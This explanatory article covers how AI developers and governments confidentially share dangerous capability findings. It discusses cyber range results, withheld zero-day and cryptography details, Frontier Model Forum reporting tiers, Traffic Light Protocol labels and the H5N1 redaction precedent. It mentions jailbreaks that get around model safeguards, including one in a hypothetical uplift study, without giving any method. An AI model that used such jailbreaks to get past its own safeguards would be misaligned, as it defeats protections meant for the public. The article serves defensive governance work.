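# Confidential sharing of dangerous AI capability findings among developers and governments

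## What is shared, by whom, and why in confidence

Confidential sharing of dangerous capability findings means that AI developers and governments privately tell one another that an AI model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Those who need such a warning include rival companies with similar models, the agencies that protect computer networks, and the makers of any software the model can break into. Publishing the findings in full would reach all of them, but it would also reach attackers.

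The practice starts with a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can give serious help with biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks, or act dangerously on its own. Some tests measure uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. In others, the model works alone. For cyber attacks, testers often use a cyber range, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes as a simulated network, built by experts, with a chain of weak points that starts when an intruder first gets in.

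UK AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts: 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, and none for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Anyone who received only the scores would misread them, because UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were working on the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

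### The layers of a finding

A finding is everything an evaluation produces, and its parts differ a good deal in usefulness and danger. For example, Irregular, a security firm that tested GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI, published some parts of its finding in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and withheld others.

Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, pits a model against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Testers give the model a goal they can check, and nobody plants a flaw for it to find. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on the challenges Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30% on the medium ones, 39% on the hard ones and zero on the group labelled "Elite". Both models did better on the hard group than on the medium one, so the predicted difficulty is only a rough guide. During the test, Astra also discovered several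 zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about.

| Layer | In Irregular's test | Who can use it | Harm if it gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems; no success against fully hardened targets | Officials and company boards deciding on a release | Small, though attackers learn which model to try |
| Score | 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 | Other developers and testers, to place their own models | Small |
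| Method | Real products, checkable goals, no planted flaws | Testers who want to judge or repeat the work | Small here; in biology the procedure may itself be instructive |
| Test items | The challenges themselves | Testers who want to run the same test | Developers may train on them, after which scores lose their meaning |
| Model outputs | Working attack code, and the steps that led to it | Teams that build safeguards and detection systems | Attackers can copy them |
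| New weaknesses | Flaws in a database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and a mobile device | The makers of those products | Attackers can exploit them until the makers issue a fix |

Layers further down the table are mostly more dangerous, and fewer people have a good use for them. Almost anyone with a say over AI policy can use the conclusion, but the exact location of a database flaw is useful mainly to the people who maintain the database. Test items are a special case because a leak may harm the test more than the public.

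Irregular published the conclusion, the scores and an outline of the method. It is reporting the flaws to the companies and projects concerned, and it withheld the technical details because some flaws may still be present in systems in use. It did disclose that the testers had disabled the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. This lets readers judge how serious the browser flaw is, since a real attacker would need another flaw to get past the sandbox.

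Outsiders can sometimes work out a withheld layer from what is public. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They named no algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. By then, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects classified networks, had published advice on which encryption to replace, in order to protect people. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, recounts how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, drew an inference from the algorithms the NSA had flagged. He inferred that the undisclosed discovery may be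 an attack on the 256-bit elliptic curves that secure much web traffic, and that the attack needs no quantum computer. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed this.

### The parties and the channels

Developers hold most findings because they have access to the models first. Six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) exchange safety and security information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit.

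Government testers evaluate models on behalf of a state. The British government set up UK AISI in 2023, and the institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems, including their abilities in chemistry and biology, by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and appeared in reports as CAISSI by November 2026. Security agencies protect networks and, in some cases, spy on those of others. They include the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Outside evaluators such as Irregular test models with a developer's cooperation and often see a finding before any government does.

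A finding can travel between these parties through four kinds of channel.

Companies can make agreements with each other, as all FMF members did in March 2025. Such an agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and it must comply with competition law because they are rivals.

A developer can also make a voluntary agreement with a government. CAISI and UK AISI test models under such agreements, often before release. UK AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a broader set of voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026.

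When the law requires reporting, a legislature or regulator defines what a company must report, to which authority and how soon, and the company cannot opt out.

Governments restrict classified information to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their job. Under US Executive Order 14409, for example, officials use a classified process to set the level of cyber capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers whose staff lack clearances may be unable to learn how the government judged their models.

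Reporting may begin without a stated legal duty and later become mandatory. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their cryptography results to the government themselves, and their statement mentions no legal duty to do so. Within days, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering a clearance requirement for sensitive research of this kind and a right to see significant findings first. The Jerusalem Post published the Reuters story as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

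### What a recipient can do, and what a leak can cost

Developers can use each other's findings to repair their own safeguards. If one company discovers a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's refusals, its competitors can check whether it works on their own models. If the company finds a dangerous capability, they can add it to their own tests.

Security agencies can warn defenders without repeating the finding. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director stated only that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption, and to find and remove several older methods. Operators can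 follow that advice without knowing any of the mathematics. In Britain, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

Findings also help developers and governments set thresholds, the levels of ability at which they require stronger precautions. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" cyber level if the model can, without human help, produce working zero-day attacks of every severity against many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. UK AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on other targets and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. An official setting a threshold needs both findings and enough detail about the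 methods to see why the results differ.

Developers can also delay a release in response to a finding. When early tests of Astra could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI increased its safeguard testing and security controls before deployment. A government that hears early enough can ask for the same measures, or for more. According to Reuters's anonymous sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Soghoian calls this a shutdown that the NSA imposed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. In both Reuters's and Soghoian's accounts, companies that reported a weakness then stopped a line of research, so a developer that shares a finding should expect that a powerful recipient may do more than pass on a warning.

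The most obvious harm from a leak is an attack that would otherwise not have happened. Replacing encryption takes a long time. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, who know exactly what is wrong, do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. If their methods leaked before then, attackers could use them against anyone who had not yet switched. A leak also hurts the company that shared the finding, because competitors may learn what its unreleased model can do. That company will probably share less the next time.

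Secrecy also has drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the week before the joint statement, when government and industry warnings seemed to conflict and even security experts could not tell how bad the problem was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and one US official felt the need to say that "bank accounts are not being drained". It is hard to know how much the withheld details contributed, because rumours of other mathematical breakthroughs were circulating and Anthropic had just published a separate, theoretical attack on the newer encryption standards. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations may rush a complicated upgrade and knock out important systems. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and leave them free to speak, which would give the public someone to believe but let more people know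 the secret.

### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes the three activities in its title by timing, direction, purpose and the people involved. People in the field often use the three terms interchangeably.

Through information sharing, developers, researchers and governments continuously exchange what they know before anything has gone wrong, so that all of them can prevent harm. Incident reporting begins when an event meets a set definition. The company then notifies a public authority within a fixed period, usually because the law requires it, so that the authority can monitor the industry. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff lead it in real time, with help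 from outside specialists or government agencies in serious cases.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can write attacks on hospital software. Telling other developers and a security agency is information sharing. If criminals later use the model against a hospital, and the event meets the legal definition of an incident, the developer must file an incident report. Cutting off the criminals' accounts and helping to trace what they did is incident response, which cannot wait until the report is filed.

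Most dangerous capability findings fall under sharing rather than incident reporting, because they are test results and no attack has occurred. The FMF counts a company's voluntary briefing of an agency about a new capability as sharing. It also warns that companies would keep quiet if taking part in a sharing forum triggered a duty to report. That reasoning is sound, but the FMF's members would be subject to such duties and have an interest in keeping them narrow. A regulator could fairly reply that a voluntary channel lets the company choose what the government hears. The FMF's other cautions are easier for all sides to accept. A deadline that assumes the company has already found the root cause will produce unreliable reports, and a law that requires reports does not provide the staff to act on them.

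Anyone who sets up or judges a channel faces four questions. The first is what to send, since a recipient may need the conclusion but not the attack code. The second is who should receive it, since an agency that can warn defenders may also be able to halt the research. The third is what terms the sender and recipient should agree on, including what the recipient may do with the finding and whether it may pass it on. The fourth is how to tell whether the channel worked. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an outside assessment, found it unclear how members of the Frontier Model Forum were carrying out and using their sharing agreement. Six months later the Forum reported that sharing had brought "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but gave no example.

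## Deciding what in a finding must be withheld

An information hazard is true information that could cause harm, or help someone cause it, if it spread. An attention hazard is subtler because it shows an attacker where to look without giving instructions. The sender can sort the layers of a finding by asking four questions about each.

Whether to withhold a detail depends partly on how much it adds to what is already public. A fact from a textbook adds little, but a report that gathers scattered facts in one place can save an attacker a long search. Removing a detail that a specialist could guess inconveniences honest readers without protecting anyone.

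What must be withheld depends partly on who could use it. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an article on the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, points out that a scientific paper's methods section describes what the researchers did but is not a step-by-step recipe. It helps experienced people more than beginners. AI weakens that protection because a capable model may supply the experience a beginner lacks. A document that was safe to publish two years ago may therefore need to be reviewed again.

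What to withhold depends partly on whether defenders can act on the finding. A database's maker can fix a flaw after learning of it, but no one can fix human biology in the same way, and a new vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software update.

Whether to withhold a detail depends partly on how long it will stay sensitive. A software flaw stays sensitive until users install the fix, and the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 will stay sensitive until operators replace the affected methods. A laboratory technique may stay dangerous for decades.

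The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biology research that could be misused, drew up a similar list for bird flu. In its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the board asks whether harm could come soon, whether countermeasures exist, whether an attacker would need much more information or skill, and how severe the harm would be. Sufficiently severe harm can settle the matter alone. Otherwise, the board's options are to adjust the content, timing or distribution of what is shared. The board admits that the answers are "informed but subjective judgments".

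### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

For biology, AI companies can start from a default list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, assigns 18 kinds of information to three audiences. Under its precautionary rule, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will create no hazard.

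Tier 1, which is for the public, covers the research question, the general field, the type of test, the participants' background, the models tested, how the evaluators calculated their results, the main findings and the study's limitations. Evaluators who use a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions) should report their methods and results in full. Any benchmark report should include one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus blacked out. The public should also learn the overall risk level before and after safeguards.

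Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, known researchers, other developers and key vendors. They may see complete threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how), detailed methods and a full interpretation of the results. They may also learn which extra tools or training the testers used to bring out the model's best performance. Many experts wanted details of these tools and training made public because they affect how a reader should interpret a score, but the FMF found no consensus and suggests publishing something vaguer, such as the hours of effort.

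Only the developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, the government see Tier 3 information. This tier covers specific weaknesses in a model, the training data that made the model better at biology, and private test sets. The FMF would allow wider sharing of a weakness once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset period such as 12 months. The time limit puts useful pressure on slow developers, but a weakness that is still unfixed when the period ends is just as useful to an attacker as it was at the start.

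Eight of the 18 items carry an asterisk, which means their tier may change with the results. For example, the model's identity is normally public, but not if the test exposed a serious weakness that others could exploit. Some experts also want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check such a claim. When a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the risk level. But if a company that usually publishes its scores suddenly publishes only a risk level, readers can guess that its model crossed the threshold.

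The FMF organised its tiers around possible harm, whereas STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, lists what outsiders need to review a result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with that standard to find changes that would noticeably improve readers' understanding. A sender can use the tiers and the list together, and should have a specific reason for leaving out anything on STREAM's list.

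### Labels for passing information on

A tier determines who receives the information first. Recipients also need to know how far they may pass it on, which cybersecurity teams indicate with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). FIRST (2022), an international association of security response teams, maintains the standard. Its current version has four labels. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, that version renamed the WHITE label CLEAR and added AMBER+STRICT, a stricter form of AMBER.

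| Label | Who else the recipient may tell | Possible use for an AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody | A working jailbreak, given to named security staff |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues who need to know | The part of a harmful task where a model helps most |
| TLP:AMBER | Those colleagues, and clients who need the information to protect themselves | Signs of misuse that a company hosting the model should watch for |
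| TLP:GREEN | Others in the same sector, but never through public channels | An outline of a new testing method |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A published report |

Plain AMBER, unlike AMBER+STRICT, lets recipients inform their clients, according to *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, guidance from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. A large AI developer has many clients, so AMBER+STRICT is safer for most biological findings. Senders may also add their own limits, such as a date for reviewing the label, and recipients must respect them.

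TLP was designed to limit harm to the organisations involved. CERT NZ's *Traffic Light Protocol*, from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, tells senders to choose RED or AMBER+STRICT by considering those organisations' privacy, reputation and operations, and does not include danger to the public among the criteria. A sender can use the labels to communicate a decision about a biological finding, but needs the four questions to make that decision.

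### What Anthropic published in 2026

Developers release most of their public test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic calls this level CB-1 and judges, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2, at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

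The card describes some tests in detail. In one, the model and human participants both designed RNA sequences. The humans had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the units of text a model processes. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, used these figures to estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. The test may therefore understate what the model can do. Anthropic's disclosure made this criticism possible without showing anyone how to make a weapon.

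Anthropic based most of its decision on expert judgements, but outsiders could see less of these. The reviewers could say only that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, three of them on chemical weapons. The number and background of participants belong in the FMF's public tier, and knowing how many took part would not help an attacker. The reviewers agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2. They objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check on biology and chemistry, although it had given outside testers a near-final model to assess other risks.

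Each Anthropic risk report covers all the company's models together, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of an earlier system card. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report with redactions. In a report on a recent Anthropic risk report, reviewers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, recommend that an outside assessor see the non-public data, ask follow-up questions and publish only conclusions. This lets the public rely on a second opinion without seeing the dangerous material.

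Two other statements show how much a result can convey without the details behind it. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that no participant in an uplift trial produced a plan that graders considered both credible and highly improved by the model. This gives the outcome and the standard without disclosing any of the plans. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Officials can see from this how much depends on the safeguards, and it gives attackers no method.

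### The bird flu papers of 2011–2012

Biologists have already tried partial publication under public scrutiny. In autumn 2011, the journals *Science* and *Nature* were each considering a paper on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one study, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. Both teams had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. About 60% of people known to have caught H5N1 had died. Holtcamp (2012) notes in *One Study, Two Paths* that this figure is disputed because it leaves out people who never saw a doctor.

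US officials asked the NSABB to review the papers. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over them. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints an article in which the board's members call this an unprecedented step for the life sciences. They wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but not how to make it do so.

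Some laboratories needed the full details, because public health workers could use the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. The recommendation therefore depended on the government sending those details to people with a legitimate need. The researchers and journals accepted this, but *Science* wanted a "written, transparent plan" for supplying responsible scientists who asked, and the government had none. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that this frustrated the security scholar John Steinbruner, who had recognised the need for such a system with his collaborators about five years earlier.

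In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under strict security. They discussed who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, and how laboratories around the world could receive the details and keep them secret. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough. Some added that knowledgeable scientists could work out the redacted parts because the methods were not new. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that the group agreed unanimously on the practical obstacles. The NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, did not support the group's call to publish in full.

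Export law made the withheld details harder to send abroad, even to the people who were meant to receive them. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that export controls normally exempt basic research, but only if scientists share it openly. When the two teams agreed to hold back details, they lost the exemption. At the NSABB's next meeting, foreign experts could read the new drafts only under special US and Dutch licences, on paper copies that they had to return.

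The board reversed itself at that meeting, on 29 and 30 March. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New field data had also made the mutations look more useful for surveillance. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could help an attacker immediately, and doubted that its benefits would come soon. The majority still wanted to withhold any additional information that would help someone build a virus with both properties.

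The Dutch government still had to approve Fouchier's paper. He faced up to six years in prison for publishing without a licence, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He received the licence in late April, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

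Board members blamed different things. Michael Imperiale told reporters that officials had ruled out sharing with only some people, which left the choice of publishing everything or nothing. Kenneth Berns told Holtcamp that there was no good international way to deliver the details and "no agency was willing to take it on". Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, blamed the officials who ran the meeting. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) describes a leaked letter in which he accused them of choosing the agenda and speakers to get a reversal. He also complained that the board had only postponed the problem until the next manuscript. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that he called the classified security briefing "useless".

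The content of the papers mattered, because the board split over one and not the other even though neither had a system for delivering the withheld details. But by March the board could no longer choose redaction, the option it had preferred in December. Its reversal is therefore weak evidence that redaction was a bad idea, and much better evidence that a sender should have a way to deliver the details before announcing that it will withhold them. In its November report, the NSABB still found no mechanism between open publication and severe restrictions such as classification. AI developers are better placed because they already have agreements with one another and with government testers.

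### A worked example

Suppose a developer recruits 180 volunteers who have studied some biology but never worked in a laboratory, and randomly divides them into three groups of 60. Each volunteer plans a harmless procedure that experts consider about as difficult as a dangerous one. In the group with only internet access, 12 people (20%) succeed. In the group that also has the new model with its safeguards off, 27 (45%) succeed. In the group that has internet access and the model with its safeguards on, 13 (22%) succeed.

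The model without safeguards raises the success rate by 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 41 points. With safeguards, the gain is so small that it could easily be due to chance. The developer also finds that the model helped mostly with one of the procedure's five stages, and that one volunteer got past the safeguards with a jailbreak.

| Recipient | What the developer sends | What the recipient can do with it |
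|---|---|---|
| The public | Field, model, volunteers' background, group sizes, success rates, interval and limitations | Judge how strong the evidence is |
| Other developers | The jailbreak, and how the testers got the best out of the model | Check their own models and run a similar study |
| Government testers | The stage where the model helped, the full threat model and selected transcripts | Test other companies' models at that stage |
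| Officials with clearances | The same material, through a classified channel | Compare it with intelligence about possible attackers |

The developer withholds the most complete answers unless a government tester shows a need for them. If the study had concerned nuclear weapons, some of the data might have been secret by law, whatever the developer preferred.

The four questions can be applied to the stage at which the model helped. This detail does not appear in published sources, and a beginner could use it to decide where to ask for help. Safeguard teams and government testers should have it because they can act on it. It will stay sensitive until comparable models refuse such requests, which may never happen for models that anyone can download and modify.

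It is harder to decide who should receive the jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) puts specific weaknesses in its most private tier, but *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the things members have agreed to exchange. The two positions are compatible if rivals whose models may have the same weakness count as needing to know. The developer could send the jailbreak under TLP:RED to named security staff at those companies and tell everyone else only that it exists.

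### Withholding too much or too little

The developer in this example would withhold too much if it published only the words "elevated biological risk". Readers could not tell a gain of 25 points from a gain of two and would not learn that the safeguards worked. Two signs of this error are that recipients keep asking questions the sender could have answered safely, and that nobody changes a test or a safeguard after receiving the report. The error can go unnoticed for a long time because people who don't know they need a defence won't report that it is missing.

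Publishing the success rates for each of the five stages would be the opposite error, because together they show where the model helped, even though each number looks harmless alone. The developer might notice the mistake only when its monitoring detects a run of questions about that stage. If it had released private test questions, the first sign might be a sudden rise in another model's score.

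A developer can check for this second error before publishing by asking a specialist who has not seen the original report to fill in the gaps in the redacted one. If the specialist succeeds within a day, the developer must either remove more or accept that the detail is effectively public.

Withholding too much is easier to correct than releasing too much, because a developer cannot take back what it has published. This is a good reason to start cautiously with the dangerous layers of a finding, provided that the developer sets a date for reviewing them and makes a named person responsible.

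## Setting up exchange between rival developers

The developer in the worked example wants to send its jailbreak to security staff at rival companies. It needs to know who they are, how to reach them securely and what they will do with the material. The companies have to settle these questions before any of them has a finding to send, because their lawyers may need months to agree.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

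Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers on what to share and how to protect those who share it. The FMF also tested simple notifications, helping to alert researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected. The agreement that followed in March 2025 was open only to members.

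The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and members may share who is behind them and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, so dangerous capability findings belong in this category.

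Recipients may use what they receive in nine ways, which the Frontier Model Forum lists in its May 2026 brief.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection | Detect attacks better and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development | Adjust safety training, for example with artificial data that closes a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
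| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Support research and independent testing |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring | Detect odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

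The list does not cover product planning or making a model more capable in general. This limit is hard to enforce because the tools and prompts that bring out a model's best performance on a biology test may also improve its ordinary scientific work, and a researcher who has read about them cannot forget them. A sender can reduce the problem by including such details only when the recipient needs them to run a test.

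The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, reports that in the first year members "successfully shared" the information covered by their agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts (requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose). None of these examples is clearly a dangerous capability finding. Members may have exchanged such findings, but the FMF has given outsiders no way to tell.

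In the same update, the FMF said it planned to run a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to set up further channels with governments. It also wanted to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. In May it was still working on adding companies and exploring exchange with governments. As of September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list includes no later report on the agreement or announcement of a new participant.

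### Choices in building a channel

A group of companies can share findings through a central hub, such as the FMF, or directly with each other. At a June hearing, Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, contrasted its multilateral exchange with the one-to-one agreements that developers have with government agencies (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Six companies dealing with each other in pairs would need 15 agreements, and ten would need 45. With a hub, they all sign the same agreement. The hub's staff can also notice when several members report the same weakness.

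Direct contact between developers is faster than going through a central hub, and fewer people see the material. A hub that stores jailbreaks and attack methods is also an attractive target for thieves. As a compromise, the hub could maintain the rules and contact list while the sender delivers the most dangerous files directly to the recipient.

Senders may want to stay anonymous, since admitting a weakness can embarrass a company or help its competitors. Anonymity works reasonably well for a jailbreak that affects many models, because recipients can try it on their own systems without knowing where it came from. It works badly for capability findings, because recipients need to know which model the testers used and how, and with only six members they could often guess the source anyway. A hub can help a little by passing recipients' questions to an anonymous sender.

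Each company must also decide which employees may see a rival's material. The FMF says it brings together the teams that build technical solutions to the risks, but it has not published any rules on access. A sender could reasonably ask for a short list of named people, with substitutes for holidays, and a log of who opened each file. The list should exclude product planners and sales staff, which competition lawyers will also want. Some safety researchers are harder to place because they also help train commercial models. They may be the people best able to fix the problem, so the company could give them access and record how they use the material. It should also keep the files away from its AI agents and out of its training data, or its next model may learn the jailbreak or the answers to a private test.

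The FMF has not said publicly what happens when a member breaks the rules. A channel should treat accidents and deliberate misuse differently. A recipient that accidentally leaks a finding needs to tell the sender within hours so that the sender can repair its safeguards, and a heavy penalty would discourage it from reporting the leak. A company that uses a rival's finding to improve a product deserves a penalty, but an expelled company would keep its powerful models and stop hearing about their weaknesses. A safer penalty would be to stop sending it other companies' capability findings while still warning it about flaws in its own models.

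### Why banks and nuclear operators contribute

An agreement like the FMF's allows companies to share information but gives them little reason to disclose bad news about themselves. The FMF's brief mentions that the nuclear energy industry has faced a similar problem, and banks have too.

Banks exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a body that circulates news of cyberattacks within one industry. The Clinton administration called for such centres in 1998, and American financial companies opened theirs, FS-ISAC, the following year. Members pay dues and, when they detect an attack, send the centre technical traces, such as a sample of the malicious software or the internet address it came from. They may withhold their names. Analysts check each report, add what they know and send it to the other members with a Traffic Light Protocol label.

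Banks risk little by sharing an attacker's internet address, because it reveals almost nothing about their business. They can benefit quickly, since criminals often use the same methods on one bank after another. In 2012 and 2013, when attackers repeatedly knocked American banks' websites offline by flooding them with traffic, the banks hit first could tell the others what to block. Analysts are also more willing to call each other when they meet regularly and take part in joint exercises. But a bank can read every warning without ever sending one, and an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) has few ways to make it contribute.

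Nuclear operators started sharing after a serious accident. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered before the reactor was seriously damaged. The lesson did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who made much the same mistake in March 1979, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

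American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year. INPO collects reports of equipment failures and operators' mistakes, selects those with lessons for other plants and sends out recommendations. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and check whether it has acted on earlier recommendations.

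INPO also grades the plants. It does not publish the grades, but the chief executives of the other utilities hear them, and a poor grade can raise what a company pays the industry's mutual insurer. INPO is backed by a federal regulator that can close a plant. In 1987 the regulator shut down Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and in early 1988 it took its criticism of the management to the company's directors. The top executives left that year.

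| | FS-ISAC | INPO | FMF agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members share | Traces of attacks | Failures, mistakes and remedies | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern |
| Cost to the sender | Low, especially if anonymous | Other executives learn of its failings | Low for many jailbreaks; high for a finding that reveals an unreleased model's abilities |
| Benefit to the sender | Early warning of the next attack | Less risk of an accident that harms the whole industry | Warning of flaws its own models may share |
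| Pressure to contribute | Habit and personal trust | Inspections, other executives, insurance and a regulator | None made public |

Sharing jailbreaks is like sharing threat information through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), because each company can immediately test a jailbreak that a rival shares and has a good reason to return the favour. Capability findings are more like the failings that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) uncovers at nuclear plants, because the sender reveals something sensitive and may get nothing back for months. Goodwill is therefore less likely to be enough, and developers may need some of the pressures that INPO puts on plant operators.

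INPO's methods would not transfer easily. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own region, so one company's secrets were of limited use to another. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. Like the utilities, though, they fear that a disaster caused by one company could bring restrictions on all of them.

### The proposed AI-ISAC

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether the centre has opened.

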